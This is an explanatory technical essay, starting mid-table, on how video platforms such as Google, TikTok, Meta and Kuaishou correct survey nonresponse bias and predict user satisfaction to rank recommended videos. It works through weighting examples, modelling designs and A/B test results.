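| Response rate | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
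| Answers | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 100 | |
| Weighted answers | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Weighted "satisfied" answers | 180 | 400 | 580 |

The raw satisfaction rate is 22 out of 28, or 79%. Keen users make up a fifth of the people surveyed but give most of the answers. Weighting corrects for this by counting each casual user's answer as a hundred casual users' answers, and each keen user's answer as ten keen users' answers. The weighted rate is 58%, which matches the true rate.

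To see why this works, let s<sub>i</sub> be 1 if person i is satisfied and 0 if not. Let r<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the person answers and 0 if not, and let p<sub>i</sub> be their chance of answering. With N people surveyed, the estimate is:

(1/N) Σ r<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> / p<sub>i</sub>

Person i adds s<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub> to the sum with probability p<sub>i</sub>, and otherwise adds nothing. Their expected contribution is p<sub>i</sub> × s<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>i</sub> = s<sub>i</sub>, the same as if they were certain to answer. Platforms use the same weights when they train models to predict survey answers, multiplying the error on each answer by 1/p<sub>i</sub>. This brings training closer to what it would be if everyone had replied.

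Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, set out two conditions for such corrections. Everyone must have some chance of replying, and among people who look the same in the platform's data, replying must be unrelated to satisfaction. Statisticians call the second condition "missing at random", a misleading name because replying can still depend heavily on anything the platform observes, such as how often someone uses the app.

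Kuaishou's trigger rule violates the first condition for quick skips, which have no chance of producing an answer. People who have left also have no chance of answering, and weighting cannot correct for either omission.

The example breaks the second condition if satisfied casual users answer at 2% and dissatisfied ones at 1%. The 400 satisfied casual users then give 8 answers and the 400 dissatisfied ones give 4. The platform gets 12 answers from 800 people, a response rate of 1.5%, so it gives each answer a weight of about 67. The weighted "satisfied" answers total 180 + 533, which puts the estimated satisfaction rate at 71%, although the true rate is still 58%. Weights of 50 for the satisfied casual users and 100 for the dissatisfied ones would correct the estimate, but the platform can't work out those weights without knowing how many nonrespondents were satisfied.

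A more elaborate method, doubly robust estimation, doesn't help here. It predicts an answer for every person surveyed, then uses the weighted answers to correct the average error in those predictions. With the right data, it gives the right result if either the predictions or the response rates are accurate. In the example it also gives 71%, because two thirds of the casual users who answer are satisfied, and the platform can't tell from anything it observes that only half of all casual users are. Li (2026), in *PUID*, calls this problem hidden confounding. Both methods remain biased under it, even if the platform estimates response rates perfectly from everything it can observe.

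### How opinions affect who answers

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested whether opinions affect who gives a rating, using Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service. Listeners could rate the current song from one to five. In August and September 2006, 35,786 of them joined a study in which they described their rating habits and rated ten randomly chosen songs. The researchers could compare these ratings with the ones people had chosen to give. Their main analysis covers 5,400 people who already had at least ten ratings on record.

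About 65% of these listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. More said they "very often" rated songs they loved (94%) or hated (78%) than songs they felt neutral about (37%).

For 400 listeners, the researchers also estimated the chance that the service had a rating for a song, depending on what that rating would be:

| What the rating would be | Chance that the service had it |
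|---|---|
| One | 1.4% |
| Two | 1.1% |
| Three | 2.7% |
| Four | 6.3% |
| Five | 22.5% |

If listeners' true opinions were spread evenly over the five ratings, the true average would be 3.0, but the average recorded rating would be about 4.4. This table looks very different from what listeners said about songs they hated, probably because it combines the chance of hearing a song with the chance of rating it. Ratings influenced what the station played, so listeners probably heard few songs they hated.

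Marlin and colleagues used these chances to predict ratings of the randomly chosen songs. The average error was 0.71 points, compared with 1.21 for a model that assumed ratings were missing at random. The improvement was smaller when the chances were learned during training, even when training started from these estimates.

When a platform picks which item to ask about, users no longer choose what to rate, but they still choose whether to reply. Christakopoulou and colleagues at Google found that response rates rose with satisfaction scores. An unanswered survey has no score, so the comparison must use group averages or predicted scores, and the paper doesn't specify which. The finding shows that satisfaction and response rates are correlated, but not that a given person is more likely to reply about a video they liked.

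Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, estimated the ratings that non-responding customers would have given. They had 8,880 customer-support conversations from a consumer-goods company, of which customers had rated only 537. They used a language model to estimate the customer's satisfaction from each transcript on a five-point scale. The average was 3.62 for the rated conversations and 2.91 for the full set. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with customers' own ratings, and the two differed by at least two points in about a fifth of the cases that could be compared. The size of the gap between the two averages is therefore uncertain. Hong and Potteiger also work for the company whose software they were testing. Their method needs transcripts, and a video feed records only behaviour.

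A platform can't assume that its raw satisfaction rate is too high, because satisfied people aren't always more likely to respond. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, cite research showing that people with extreme opinions in either direction are more likely to write product reviews. But in earnings surveys, people with very low or very high earnings are the least likely to answer.

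### Google's model of who replies

Christakopoulou and colleagues used one neural network to predict both how satisfied a user would say they were and whether they would reply. Both predictions use the same data about the user, the item and the context, such as the user's favourite topics, the item's age and the time of day. The researchers trained the satisfaction prediction only on answers, and the response prediction on every survey Google showed. During training, they weighted each answer by the inverse of the predicted chance of a reply.

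Users answered only about 2% of surveys, which made the response output hard to train. The researchers got better results by keeping only one ignored survey for each answered one, then adjusting the predictions to match the true response rate.

Google also limited the weights, because large weights make estimates unstable. In the keen-and-casual example, one casual user changing their answer would move the result by ten percentage points. By a standard formula, the 28 weighted answers are about as precise as 12 equally weighted ones. Google set the limits at the weights for the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response, so the quarter of users least likely to reply all got the same maximum weight. Limiting the weights brings back some of the bias. In the example, capping the casual users' weight at 50 instead of 100 would give a satisfaction rate of 63%, between the true 58% and the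 raw 79%.

The model trained on weighted answers made smaller errors than one trained on unweighted answers for people predicted to be unlikely to reply, and did no worse for those predicted to be likely to. In an A/B test in the live recommender, the weighted model reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The drop was largest in the groups of users with the lowest response rates, while unsatisfying engagement rose slightly in the group with the highest. The researchers had formed these groups by randomly combining browser cookies, so the groups' response rates differed partly by chance.

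The paper describes Google's data as "missing-not-at-random" and suggests that how much a user likes an item affects both whether they reply and what rating they give. But its weights are based only on features Google can observe. If people with the same features reply more often when they are more satisfied, the weights won't remove the kind of error that produced the 71% in the example.

### TikTok's survey-submit model

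*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar correction at TikTok, which puts two kinds of survey in its feed. One measures satisfaction with the answers "I like it", "I don't like it" and a neutral option. The other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" can then choose reasons, such as sexually suggestive or violent content. A model estimates the chance of each answer, and these estimates go into the ranking score.

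A separate survey-submit model estimates the chance that a user will answer a survey. It learns from every survey TikTok shows, using the user's demographics, data about the video and the engagement it has received. One of the most important inputs is how many surveys the user has answered before. Yu and colleagues start from this equation, in which "shown" means that the survey appeared:

P(like | shown) = P(like | answered) × P(answered | shown)

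Taken literally, the left side is the chance that someone answers and likes the video, so an ignored survey counts the same as a dislike. In the keen-and-casual example, its average is 22 out of 1,000, or 2.2%. A platform needs the chance that a person would say they liked the video if they answered, averaged over everyone surveyed. Yu and colleagues propose weights of 1/P(answered | shown), which estimate that average if answers are missing at random.

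They use the same weights to judge A/B tests. If p̂ is the predicted chance of an answer, the corrected rate for a problem such as sexual content is:

Corrected rate = (sum of 1/p̂ over answers reporting the problem) / (sum of 1/p̂ over all answers)

Weighting made the survey prediction model more accurate across all users who answered. Yu and colleagues report AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. With weighting, AUC rose from 0.742 to 0.766 for satisfaction, from 0.753 to 0.781 for sexual content, and from 0.785 to 0.796 for unsuitable content.

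The next table gives the results for people less likely to answer. The last two columns show how far the average prediction was above or below the actual rate.

| Survey | Predicted chance of answering | AUC before | AUC after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Lowest quarter | 0.710 | 0.855 | −7% | −2% |
| Satisfaction | Second-lowest quarter | 0.671 | 0.717 | +16% | +1% |
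| Sexual content | Lowest quarter | 0.750 | 0.867 | −74% | −46% |
| Sexual content | Second-lowest quarter | 0.918 | 0.941 | −63% | +25% |
| Unsuitable content | Lowest quarter | 0.672 | 0.697 | +57% | −30% |
| Unsuitable content | Second-lowest quarter | 0.668 | 0.725 | −4% | −2% |

Weighting improved every AUC in the table. But these figures can only be computed for users who answered, so the "reluctant" users are people who answered despite seeming unlikely to. The table doesn't show what silent users thought. Among the most reluctant quarter of those who answered, the weighted model still predicted only about half as many complaints about sexual content as they made.

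Yu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need survey answers. For each user, they measured how well the model's predictions separated the videos the person had reported or disliked from the rest. For the satisfaction survey, they used likes, shares and favourites instead. Adding the weights to a model whose design they had already improved raised these scores by only about 0.005, for example from 0.712 to 0.717 for satisfaction, and raised ordinary AUC by about 0.002 or less. Much of the weights' apparent benefit therefore disappears when the starting model is better.

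In A/B tests, the weighted model reduced the rate of survey complaints by 1.44% for sexual content and 3.53% for unsuitable content. On the corrected measure, complaints about sexual content fell by 3.9%, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that the method works. But the survey-submit model supplied the weights for both training and the corrected measure, so any errors in its estimates would affect both.

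Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of who replies, as Yildiz and colleagues showed with a simulation. They gave two groups the same true satisfaction, but made one group answer 15% of surveys and the other 9%, with the likelihood of replying related to satisfaction. The average answers differed by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an analyst comparing them would have found an effect where none existed. The simulation doesn't show that this happened at TikTok.

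Counts of reports and dislikes don't depend on who answers a survey, so they are better evidence. After TikTok launched the survey model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. But the launched model also included the design improvements, so these figures don't measure how much the weights contributed.

TikTok's survey answers are probably not missing at random. Counting a user's past answers accounts for people who habitually reply, but not for someone who ignores most surveys and answers when a particular video delights or disgusts them. The video's overall engagement may capture some of that reaction, but not the part that is personal to the user. Yu and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the survey-submit model and mention no limit on its weights. They acknowledge that some people may answer at random. Weighting makes this worse, because a careless tap by someone with a 0.5%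 chance of answering counts 200 times. They also say their approach corrects for which videos and surveys users are exposed to, but they explain only the correction for who replies.

### What the ignored surveys might have contained

We can learn very little from survey answers without assuming something about the people who didn't answer. Chen and colleagues calculate the limits by assuming first that every missing answer was the lowest possible rating, then that every one was the highest. If 2% of people answer a five-star survey and their average is 4.5, the true average could be anywhere from 1.07 to 4.99. In the original keen-and-casual example, with 22 "satisfied" answers from 1,000 people, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 99.4%.

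Chen and colleagues narrow the range by using a variable the platform observes for everyone, including people who did not answer. Among people who are equally satisfied and have the same observed characteristics, this variable must be unrelated to whether they reply.

In the version of the example where weighting gave 71%, if 80% of satisfied casual users and 20% of dissatisfied ones finish the video, the platform can learn both figures from the casual users who answered. Two thirds of them said they were satisfied, so if those who did not answer were similar, 60% of the non-responders should have finished. Only about 50% did, which is what the platform would see if half of them were satisfied. Using that satisfaction rate for the non-responders brings the overall estimate back to 58%.

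The method needs only a rough indicator of satisfaction, but a less informative one may only narrow the range of possible answers. Chen and colleagues tested the method in partly simulated experiments on real customer-service dialogues, using language models to rate aspects of each dialogue. These ratings made the ranges about 89% narrower.

Finishing a video might not meet the condition in a real feed. Kuaishou shows its survey at the bottom of the screen while the video plays, so people who keep watching have longer to tap it, however satisfied they are. Chen and colleagues provide a way to check how much the range widens if the condition holds only approximately.

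Li trains a model to perform well even if the true response chances differ from the estimated ones by some margin. Earlier versions used the same margin for everyone, while Li estimates one for each user and item. The method assumes that hidden factors matter little where observed features already predict well whether the data will contain a rating. But at very low response rates, a small hidden influence can greatly distort the estimate. In the example, knowing whether a casual user is satisfied would remove only about 1% of the uncertainty about whether they reply, yet ignoring it moves the estimate by 13 percentage points.

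A platform can also measure the bias by getting answers from a small random sample of people, much as Marlin and colleagues' Yahoo study collected ratings for a random sample of songs. Suppose the platform paid a random sample of casual users to answer and learned that half were satisfied. It already knows that 8 of the 800 casual users, or 1%, answered the ordinary survey and were satisfied. Dividing 1% by 50% gives a response rate of 2% for satisfied casual users, and the same calculation gives 1% for dissatisfied ones. For as long as those rates held, the platform could weight each ordinary survey answer by 50 if the casual user was satisfied and by 100 if not. This works only if nearly everyone in the paid sample answers honestly. Even the Yahoo study's sample was not fully random, because the listeners had volunteered by clicking a link.

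## Predicting answers for every item and putting them into the ranking

Weighting can make a small set of survey answers more representative, but it doesn't fill in answers for videos the platform never asked about. A recommender has to order hundreds of videos for each user, and many users have never answered a survey. Platforms therefore train a survey prediction model to estimate how a user would have answered, and use the estimate in place of the missing answer.

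The training data have one row for each answered survey. Each row records what the platform knew about the user, the video and the situation, followed by the answer, which platforms usually reduce to satisfied or not satisfied. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probabilities to rows that ended in "satisfied" and low ones to the rest. The model can then predict the answer for any other user and video. Suppose Dana has never answered a survey but finishes most baking videos, and 85% of people with similar histories say that a bread tutorial satisfied them. The model would predict about an 85% chance that the tutorial would satisfy Dana.

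Platforms can predict a user's survey answer before or after the user watches a video. A live ranking needs the prediction beforehand, when the platform knows only the video and the user's history. Predicting afterwards is easier because the platform also knows how long the user watched. That later prediction comes too late to rank the video, but it can help train the recommender for future recommendations.

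### Google's prediction head

*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that predicts survey answers after a user has viewed an item. The researchers tested it on a large commercial platform that recommends in two stages. Several candidate generators each pick promising items from the whole catalogue, then a ranker orders the combined list. The researchers changed one of the candidate generators and left the ranker unchanged.

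The generator they changed uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The action here is recommending an item, and the reward normally measures engagement. The program has a policy, which gives every item a probability of recommendation based on the user's history and details such as the time of day. A training method called REINFORCE raises the probability of each past recommendation in proportion to the rewards that followed it. Later rewards count for less:

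R<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> + …

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the rewards measure only engagement, the policy learns to recommend whatever people engage with.

Christakopoulou and colleagues looked at more than two million interactions that had survey answers to see what such a policy would miss. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item. But people who had finished the same share of an item often gave quite different ratings, so completion alone was a poor guide to satisfaction. The answers were also too rare to add to the reward directly, since only about one engagement in thousands had a survey answer.

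The researchers therefore gave the policy's neural network a second output, or head, that predicts satisfaction. Both heads use the same numerical descriptions of users and items, which the network learns from a huge amount of behavioural data. The satisfaction head only has to learn to predict survey answers from those descriptions, which takes far less data than starting from nothing. Its training doesn't alter the shared descriptions, so the few survey answers can't disrupt the policy. The policy trains on engagement alone until the satisfaction head is good enough to use.

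Most people who answered gave high ratings. The researchers counted fours and fives as satisfying and gave the lower ratings extra weight in training, which kept the high ratings from dominating. Weights of three and five worked best, and much larger weights made both heads less accurate. This weighting is separate from propensity weighting, which corrects for who replies.

The extra weight also makes every predicted probability of satisfaction too low. If 80% of answers are satisfied and each dissatisfied one counts four times, the two groups carry equal weight in training, and the average prediction drops to 50%. The usual correction multiplies the predicted odds of satisfaction by the same weight. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80%. Christakopoulou and colleagues report that both the weighting and a correction of this kind were important in the live system.

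They also tested which information the head needed. Time spent on an item predicted satisfaction less well than the item's identity, but adding time spent to the identities of the item and its creator helped considerably. The user's history and context alone predicted answers as well as all the item information together, and using everything worked best.

The strong result for user history could be partly because some people rate nearly everything highly. Identifying those people raises a model's overall accuracy but doesn't help rank videos for any one of them. TikTok's researchers avoided this problem in one of their tests by comparing videos separately for each user.

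### Multiplying, cutting off and adding

Once Google had a predicted answer for every viewing, it had to combine that prediction with engagement. The simplest method multiplies the two. The version that worked best also set the reward to zero when the predicted chance of satisfaction was below 0.75. In the made-up example below, each video's score shows how strongly a given rule would favour it.

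| Rule | Video A | Video B | Video C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 10 | 6 | 4 | A, B, C |
| Predicted satisfaction | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | C, B, A |
| Engagement × satisfaction | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | A, B, C |
| The same, but zero below 0.75 | 0 | 4.8 | 3.8 | B, C, A |
| Engagement × satisfaction squared | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 | B, C, A |
| Engagement + 10 × satisfaction | 15 | 14 | 13.5 | A, B, C |
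| Engagement + 20 × satisfaction | 20 | 22 | 23 | C, B, A |

Multiplying leaves the order unchanged, even though half of A's viewers would be dissatisfied. The threshold puts A last. In the live test, plain multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. One reason may be that most predictions are fairly high. If they all lie between 0.5 and 1, multiplying by them can at most double one video's reward relative to another's, but engagement can differ by much more.

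Raising the prediction to a power above one, such as squaring it, widens the gaps between videos. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that this did slightly better than plain multiplication, but made no significant difference once the threshold was added.

Near the threshold, a small difference in predicted satisfaction decides whether a video gets any reward. With an engagement of 10, a video predicted to satisfy 76% of viewers gets 7.6 and one predicted to satisfy 74% gets nothing, although the model can hardly be accurate to within two points. The rule also works badly for strict raters. If the predictions for someone never reach 0.75, none of their viewing is rewarded, and the policy learns nothing about what they prefer. Nor does a reward of zero penalize a video directly. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so the video becomes less likely to be recommended only as others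 become more likely.

TikTok adds its survey predictions instead. Yu and colleagues give this formula for the final score of a video:

final score = w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + other scores

Each p is the predicted chance of a particular survey answer, and each w is the weight on it. The other scores include predictions of likes and follows. Some survey answers are complaints, such as "I don't like it", so their weights would presumably be negative.

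With addition, enough engagement can make up for any level of dissatisfaction. The ranking also depends heavily on the weight given to satisfaction. In the table, a weight below about 13.3 keeps the order A, B, C, and a weight above that reverses it. No weight puts B first, though B is the only video that does reasonably well on both measures. With multiplication, a video that would satisfy everyone who watched it scores almost nothing if it produces little engagement, so both of Google's rules still favour long viewing among equally satisfying videos.

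### Google's month-long test

The A/B test ran for over a month on a fixed set of randomly assigned users. The control group's candidate generator learned from engagement alone, while the treatment group's used predicted satisfaction with the threshold.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfying engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
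| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two measures, the main test of success, are partly predictions. Survey answers covered too few viewings, so the researchers used a separate model to estimate how satisfied people were with each item and combined its estimates with observed engagement. This model's inputs and structure differed considerably from the satisfaction head's, so the two were less likely to make the same mistakes. But both learned to predict survey answers, so both could overrate the same items if dissatisfied people tend not to reply.

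The measure may be biased towards models that resemble it. Predicting whether someone would be satisfied worked better in the live test than predicting their exact rating, and Christakopoulou and colleagues suggest this may be because the measuring model was trained in a similar way. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence, because the satisfaction head neither took them as inputs nor was trained to predict them. All three improved, as did the survey answers.

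The effects are small, but the experiment changed only one of several candidate generators and left the ranker unchanged. Using predicted satisfaction in the ranker as well might have had a larger effect.

### Meta's layer on top of engagement predictions

Meta uses a simpler design for Facebook Reels, where the survey asks how well a video matches the user's interests. The main ranking model already predicts many behaviours for each video, such as likes and watch time. Meta's interest model is a light layer that combines these predictions with some new information about the user and the video to estimate the chance of a favourable survey answer. Because the main model has already done most of the work of describing users and videos, the layer can learn from the thousands of answers Meta collects each day.

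Meta compared this model with the rule of thumb it had been using to identify people's interests:

| | Old rule | Interest model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all judgements that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures also reveal how common real matches were. If m is the share of videos that matched, the share of wrong judgements is:

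1 − accuracy = m × (1 − recall) + m × recall × (1/precision − 1)

The first term counts the matches the method missed, and the second counts the videos it wrongly called matches. Both columns of the table give an m of about 39%. A model that always predicted "no match" would therefore be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rule. The new model's accuracy is about ten points higher than that of always predicting "no match".

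Of 1,000 surveyed videos, about 393 would be real matches. The interest model would select about 411 videos, including 260 of the real matches, and miss the other 133. It improves a lot on the old rule, but 151 of the videos it selects, more than a third, would not be real matches.

The model's score is one input to the final ranking formula. Videos with a high predicted match get a modest boost, and those with a low one move down. Meta also uses the predictions earlier in the process, to revise its profile of each user's interests and find more videos that fit it. Some of the models that search for candidates learn to imitate the interest model, a technique called distillation. Because these models learn from predicted survey answers rather than actual ones, they can reproduce the interest model's errors and add their own.

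In Meta's A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The improvement in ratings can't be compared with Google's much smaller one, because the companies asked different questions and Google changed only one source of candidates. Meta's ratings also measured how well videos matched people's interests, not how much people enjoyed them.

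### Kuaishou's separate pathway

Kuaishou first tried a two-stage method, SAQRec. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to predict survey answers, using propensity weighting, and used its predictions to train a second model that made the recommendations. Their data covered 9,756 users over a week in 2023, with about 6.5 million interactions and 62,000 survey answers, 71% of which reported satisfaction. The second model used the predicted answers to divide each person's past clicks into nine levels of satisfaction, and learned to predict both the next click and the next survey answer.

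Zhang and colleagues tested offline whether the recommender could pick out the next video a person clicked when it was mixed with 99 others. It put the right video first 36.4% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the best competing method. Survey answers therefore helped predict clicks, but this test doesn't show whether people were more satisfied. In a seven-day A/B test on 10% of the app's main traffic, average watch time per user rose by 0.124% and the ratio of positive to negative feedback by 0.333%.

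Li and colleagues replaced this with a system called EASQ. They objected that a satisfaction model trained in advance can't keep adapting to new survey answers, while Kuaishou's main ranking model updates continuously. But if the answers were added to the stream of behavioural data, clicks and watch time would outweigh them, so EASQ gives the answers their own part of the model.

Li and colleagues justify asking "Are you satisfied with this video?" by citing the 1997 paper by Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin on experienced utility. They say questions about interests, like Meta's, capture people's longer-term tastes and not the quality of the current experience. But their own question asks for a judgement of the video so far, so the answer is closer to remembered utility than to instant utility, even though the question appears during playback.

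They also checked the answers against behaviour. People tended to engage more with videos they said they were satisfied with than with videos in general, and less with those they were dissatisfied with. This suggests that people weren't answering at random. It doesn't show that the survey adds much to behavioural data, since answers that matched behaviour perfectly would add nothing.

#### Low-rank adapters

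The survey answers enter the model through a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to a large neural network. Part of such a network might multiply its inputs by a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, and a handful of survey answers is too little data to adjust all one million reliably. The adapter leaves the table unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two thin tables of, say, 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 numbers. These contain only 16,000 numbers, 1.6% as many, so the correction can fit a few broad patterns but not each individual answer.

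Kuaishou adds the adapter's output to the main model's and sends the result to two branches. One learns to rank videos by behaviour, and the other learns from surveys to rank satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones. Training the behaviour branch can't change the adapter, and training the survey branch can't change the main model, but both branches can still use what the adapter and the main model have learned.

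#### Preference optimization

Kuaishou ranks its feed only by the behavioural branch's score, so it uses direct preference optimization to transfer what the survey branch has learned to the behavioural branch. The technique comes from language model training, where people say which of two replies they prefer, and training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference to keep the new model from changing too much.

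EASQ compares two videos instead, one that satisfied the user and one that didn't. Its reference is the survey branch, which keeps changing as new answers arrive. Let m⁺ and m⁻ be the main model's scores for the satisfying and dissatisfying videos, and let s⁺ and s⁻ be the survey branch's scores. Training tries to reduce this quantity:

−log σ(β[log(m⁺/s⁺) − log(m⁻/s⁻)])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which Kuaishou sets to 0.1, controls how much the reference matters. The quantity falls when the main model raises the satisfying video's score relative to the other. Suppose the main model scores the satisfying video 0.6 and the other 0.5, while the survey branch scores them 0.8 and 0.4. The main model already scores the satisfying video higher, but the ratio of its scores is only 1.2, compared with the survey branch's 2. Training therefore widens the gap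 between the main model's scores slightly more than it would if the ratios matched.

Li and colleagues found that increasing the weight on this step improved the ranking up to a point. Beyond that, the main model captured behaviour less well and the results got worse. Of the changes they tried, removing the adapter harmed the results most.

#### Results at Kuaishou

Li and colleagues ran an A/B test for seven days in two parts of the platform, using 5.1% of its main traffic.

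| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied survey answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| Dissatisfied survey answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Shares | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together, as they did at Meta, possibly because people watch more when the feed satisfies them. Since engagement still dominates the ranking, these systems may instead mainly find satisfying videos among those that already engage people. EASQ's extra networks may also have made the whole model better at prediction. The live test can't separate these explanations because the control group used the existing model, which had neither the adapter nor the survey branch.

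The offline tests are more informative on that point, because Li and colleagues rebuilt the competing survey methods on the same basic model. They measured how often the top video in each method's list was one that satisfied the user. In the second setting, this happened 51.1% of the time for EASQ, 48.1% for SAQRec, and 44.9% for their version of Google's satisfaction head, though Google might have tuned its own method better.

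#### Improving satisfaction without more answers

In July 2026, a Kuaishou team, most of whom had worked on EASQ, tried to improve on it without using more survey answers. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that behavioural predictions often conflict. For example, a video may rank first for expected watch time but near the bottom for expected likes. Ordinary training weights every pair of videos equally, so the easy pairs, on which all the predictions agree, dominate the training.

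Their model gives each video a score μ and an uncertainty σ², and trains the uncertainty to be larger when the behavioural predictions disagree. The chance that video i should rank above video j is then:

Φ((μ<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>) / √(σ<sub>i</sub>² + σ<sub>j</sub>²))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which gives 50% when the scores are equal. Training gives more weight to pairs with more uncertainty, so the hard cases influence the model more. Shao and colleagues report that this improved both EASQ and an earlier system that used behaviour alone, and brought the ranking closer to people's survey answers. Some of the gap between engagement and satisfaction may therefore exist because behavioural signals are combined badly, not because they lack information.

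Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which Facebook used light negative feedback that users volunteered, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to predict what people would dislike. Adding that prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%.

### How much the predictions miss

One platform at the workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues said that its survey prediction models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, though some do better. Predictions with that correlation explain about 4% (0.2²) of the variance in answers. The unexplained 96% includes most of the differences in how people react to a particular video.

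If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, a model whose predictions have a 0.2 correlation with the answers will correctly pick the more satisfying of two viewings about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a model is barely useful to any one person deciding between two videos.

It is more useful for choosing a few videos from a large pool. If a platform picked the 10 videos with the highest predictions out of 500, their average satisfaction would be about 0.48 standard deviations above the pool's average, on the same assumptions. This also assumes that the correlation is just as high for the top videos, which it may not be if they differ from the ones people had rated. But weak predictions can change what a feed contains. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers when ranking political content, and views of misinformation fell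 by 12%.

The 4% figure also makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because some of the variation in answers is noise that no model could predict and that a platform wouldn't want predicted. The same person might rate the same video differently on another day, and some people tap at random.

A weak model's predictions should also stay close to the average. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star and predictions correlate with them at 0.2, well-calibrated predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.2 stars, so about two thirds of them fall within 0.2 stars of the average. A video that a person would love and one they would hate can get nearly the same predicted rating. Predictions of watch time or likes often vary more, in which case they dominate the ranking unless the platform amplifies the survey term. Google's threshold is one way to do that, but it also amplifies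 the prediction errors.

Cunningham and colleagues report that prediction accuracy differs between users and between types of content, such as cats and politics. A model might do well overall because it predicts reactions to cat videos well, even if its predictions about political posts are close to useless. Several platforms thought they might need to collect extra answers where the model is weak. Meta says it still needs to better serve people with little engagement history.

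Platforms run surveys because behaviour is a poor guide to satisfaction, but these models use behaviour to predict the survey answers. The surveys still add information, because the model learns from the answers how each behaviour relates to satisfaction. If people who watch celebrity gossip to the end often say they are dissatisfied, the model can learn to treat a completed gossip video as a bad sign. But a model can't distinguish between videos that look the same in its data. Suppose two cooking videos have the same predicted watch time, likes and shares, and people are glad to have seen one but regret the other. A layer that used only those predictions would have to give both the same score. Meta adds other information about users and videos partly for this reason, and Google's results suggest that including the identity of the particular item helps a good deal.

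Even a model that predicted survey answers perfectly would reproduce the errors in them. If people neglect a video's length or give too much weight to its ending, the recommender will apply those errors to every video it ranks.

### Predicting answers with language models

A large language model might detect things about a video that like counts and watch time miss. In 2026, researchers tried several ways of using one to predict satisfaction, mostly outside video feeds.

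*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) comes closest to the methods above. It covers the AI-written summaries that search engines place above their results. A language model infers whether a summary satisfied a user from what the user did after seeing it. The model did better than standard machine-learning models, both when survey answers were scarce and when there were enough to train it further. Fixed rules about what a given behaviour means did worse. The methods that used behaviour generally performed best, so behavioural data is still useful when a language model makes the predictions.

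Without that kind of help, the results are much weaker. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked ready-made language models to predict whether users of a research assistant would be satisfied with its output, including its guesses about them. The predictions were unreliable, and neither giving the models three or six examples nor asking a simpler question made a difference. The paper recommends training models on real users' answers, so a platform would still need its surveys.

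A simulated answer can also be based on the assumption that the survey is supposed to test. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) uses a language model to imitate people who see online advertisements, and has it give a satisfaction score from one to four. It instructs the model to normally give a score of at least three after a click, and to explain any exception, such as an accidental tap. That may be reasonable for simulating advertising, but a platform that trained its feed on such scores would largely be training it to treat clicks as satisfaction.

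*Aplaud* (2026) predicts how individual people will answer survey questions by giving each person a small low-rank layer inside a language model. It relies on data in which everyone has answered the same questions. A video platform has millions of videos and at most a few answers from each person, so the method would need substantial changes to work there.

Speed is another obstacle. LinkedIn tried a language model that read a description of each post and its statistics as text and predicted whether the member would click. According to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), early offline results were promising, but the model never beat the existing one in live tests. Its long text inputs also took a lot of computation, and LinkedIn replaced it with a design that represents each post in a member's history with two units of input. The language model was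 built on systems such as Llama 3, which are now old. A current one might predict clicks better, but it would still have to score posts in the moment before a feed loads.

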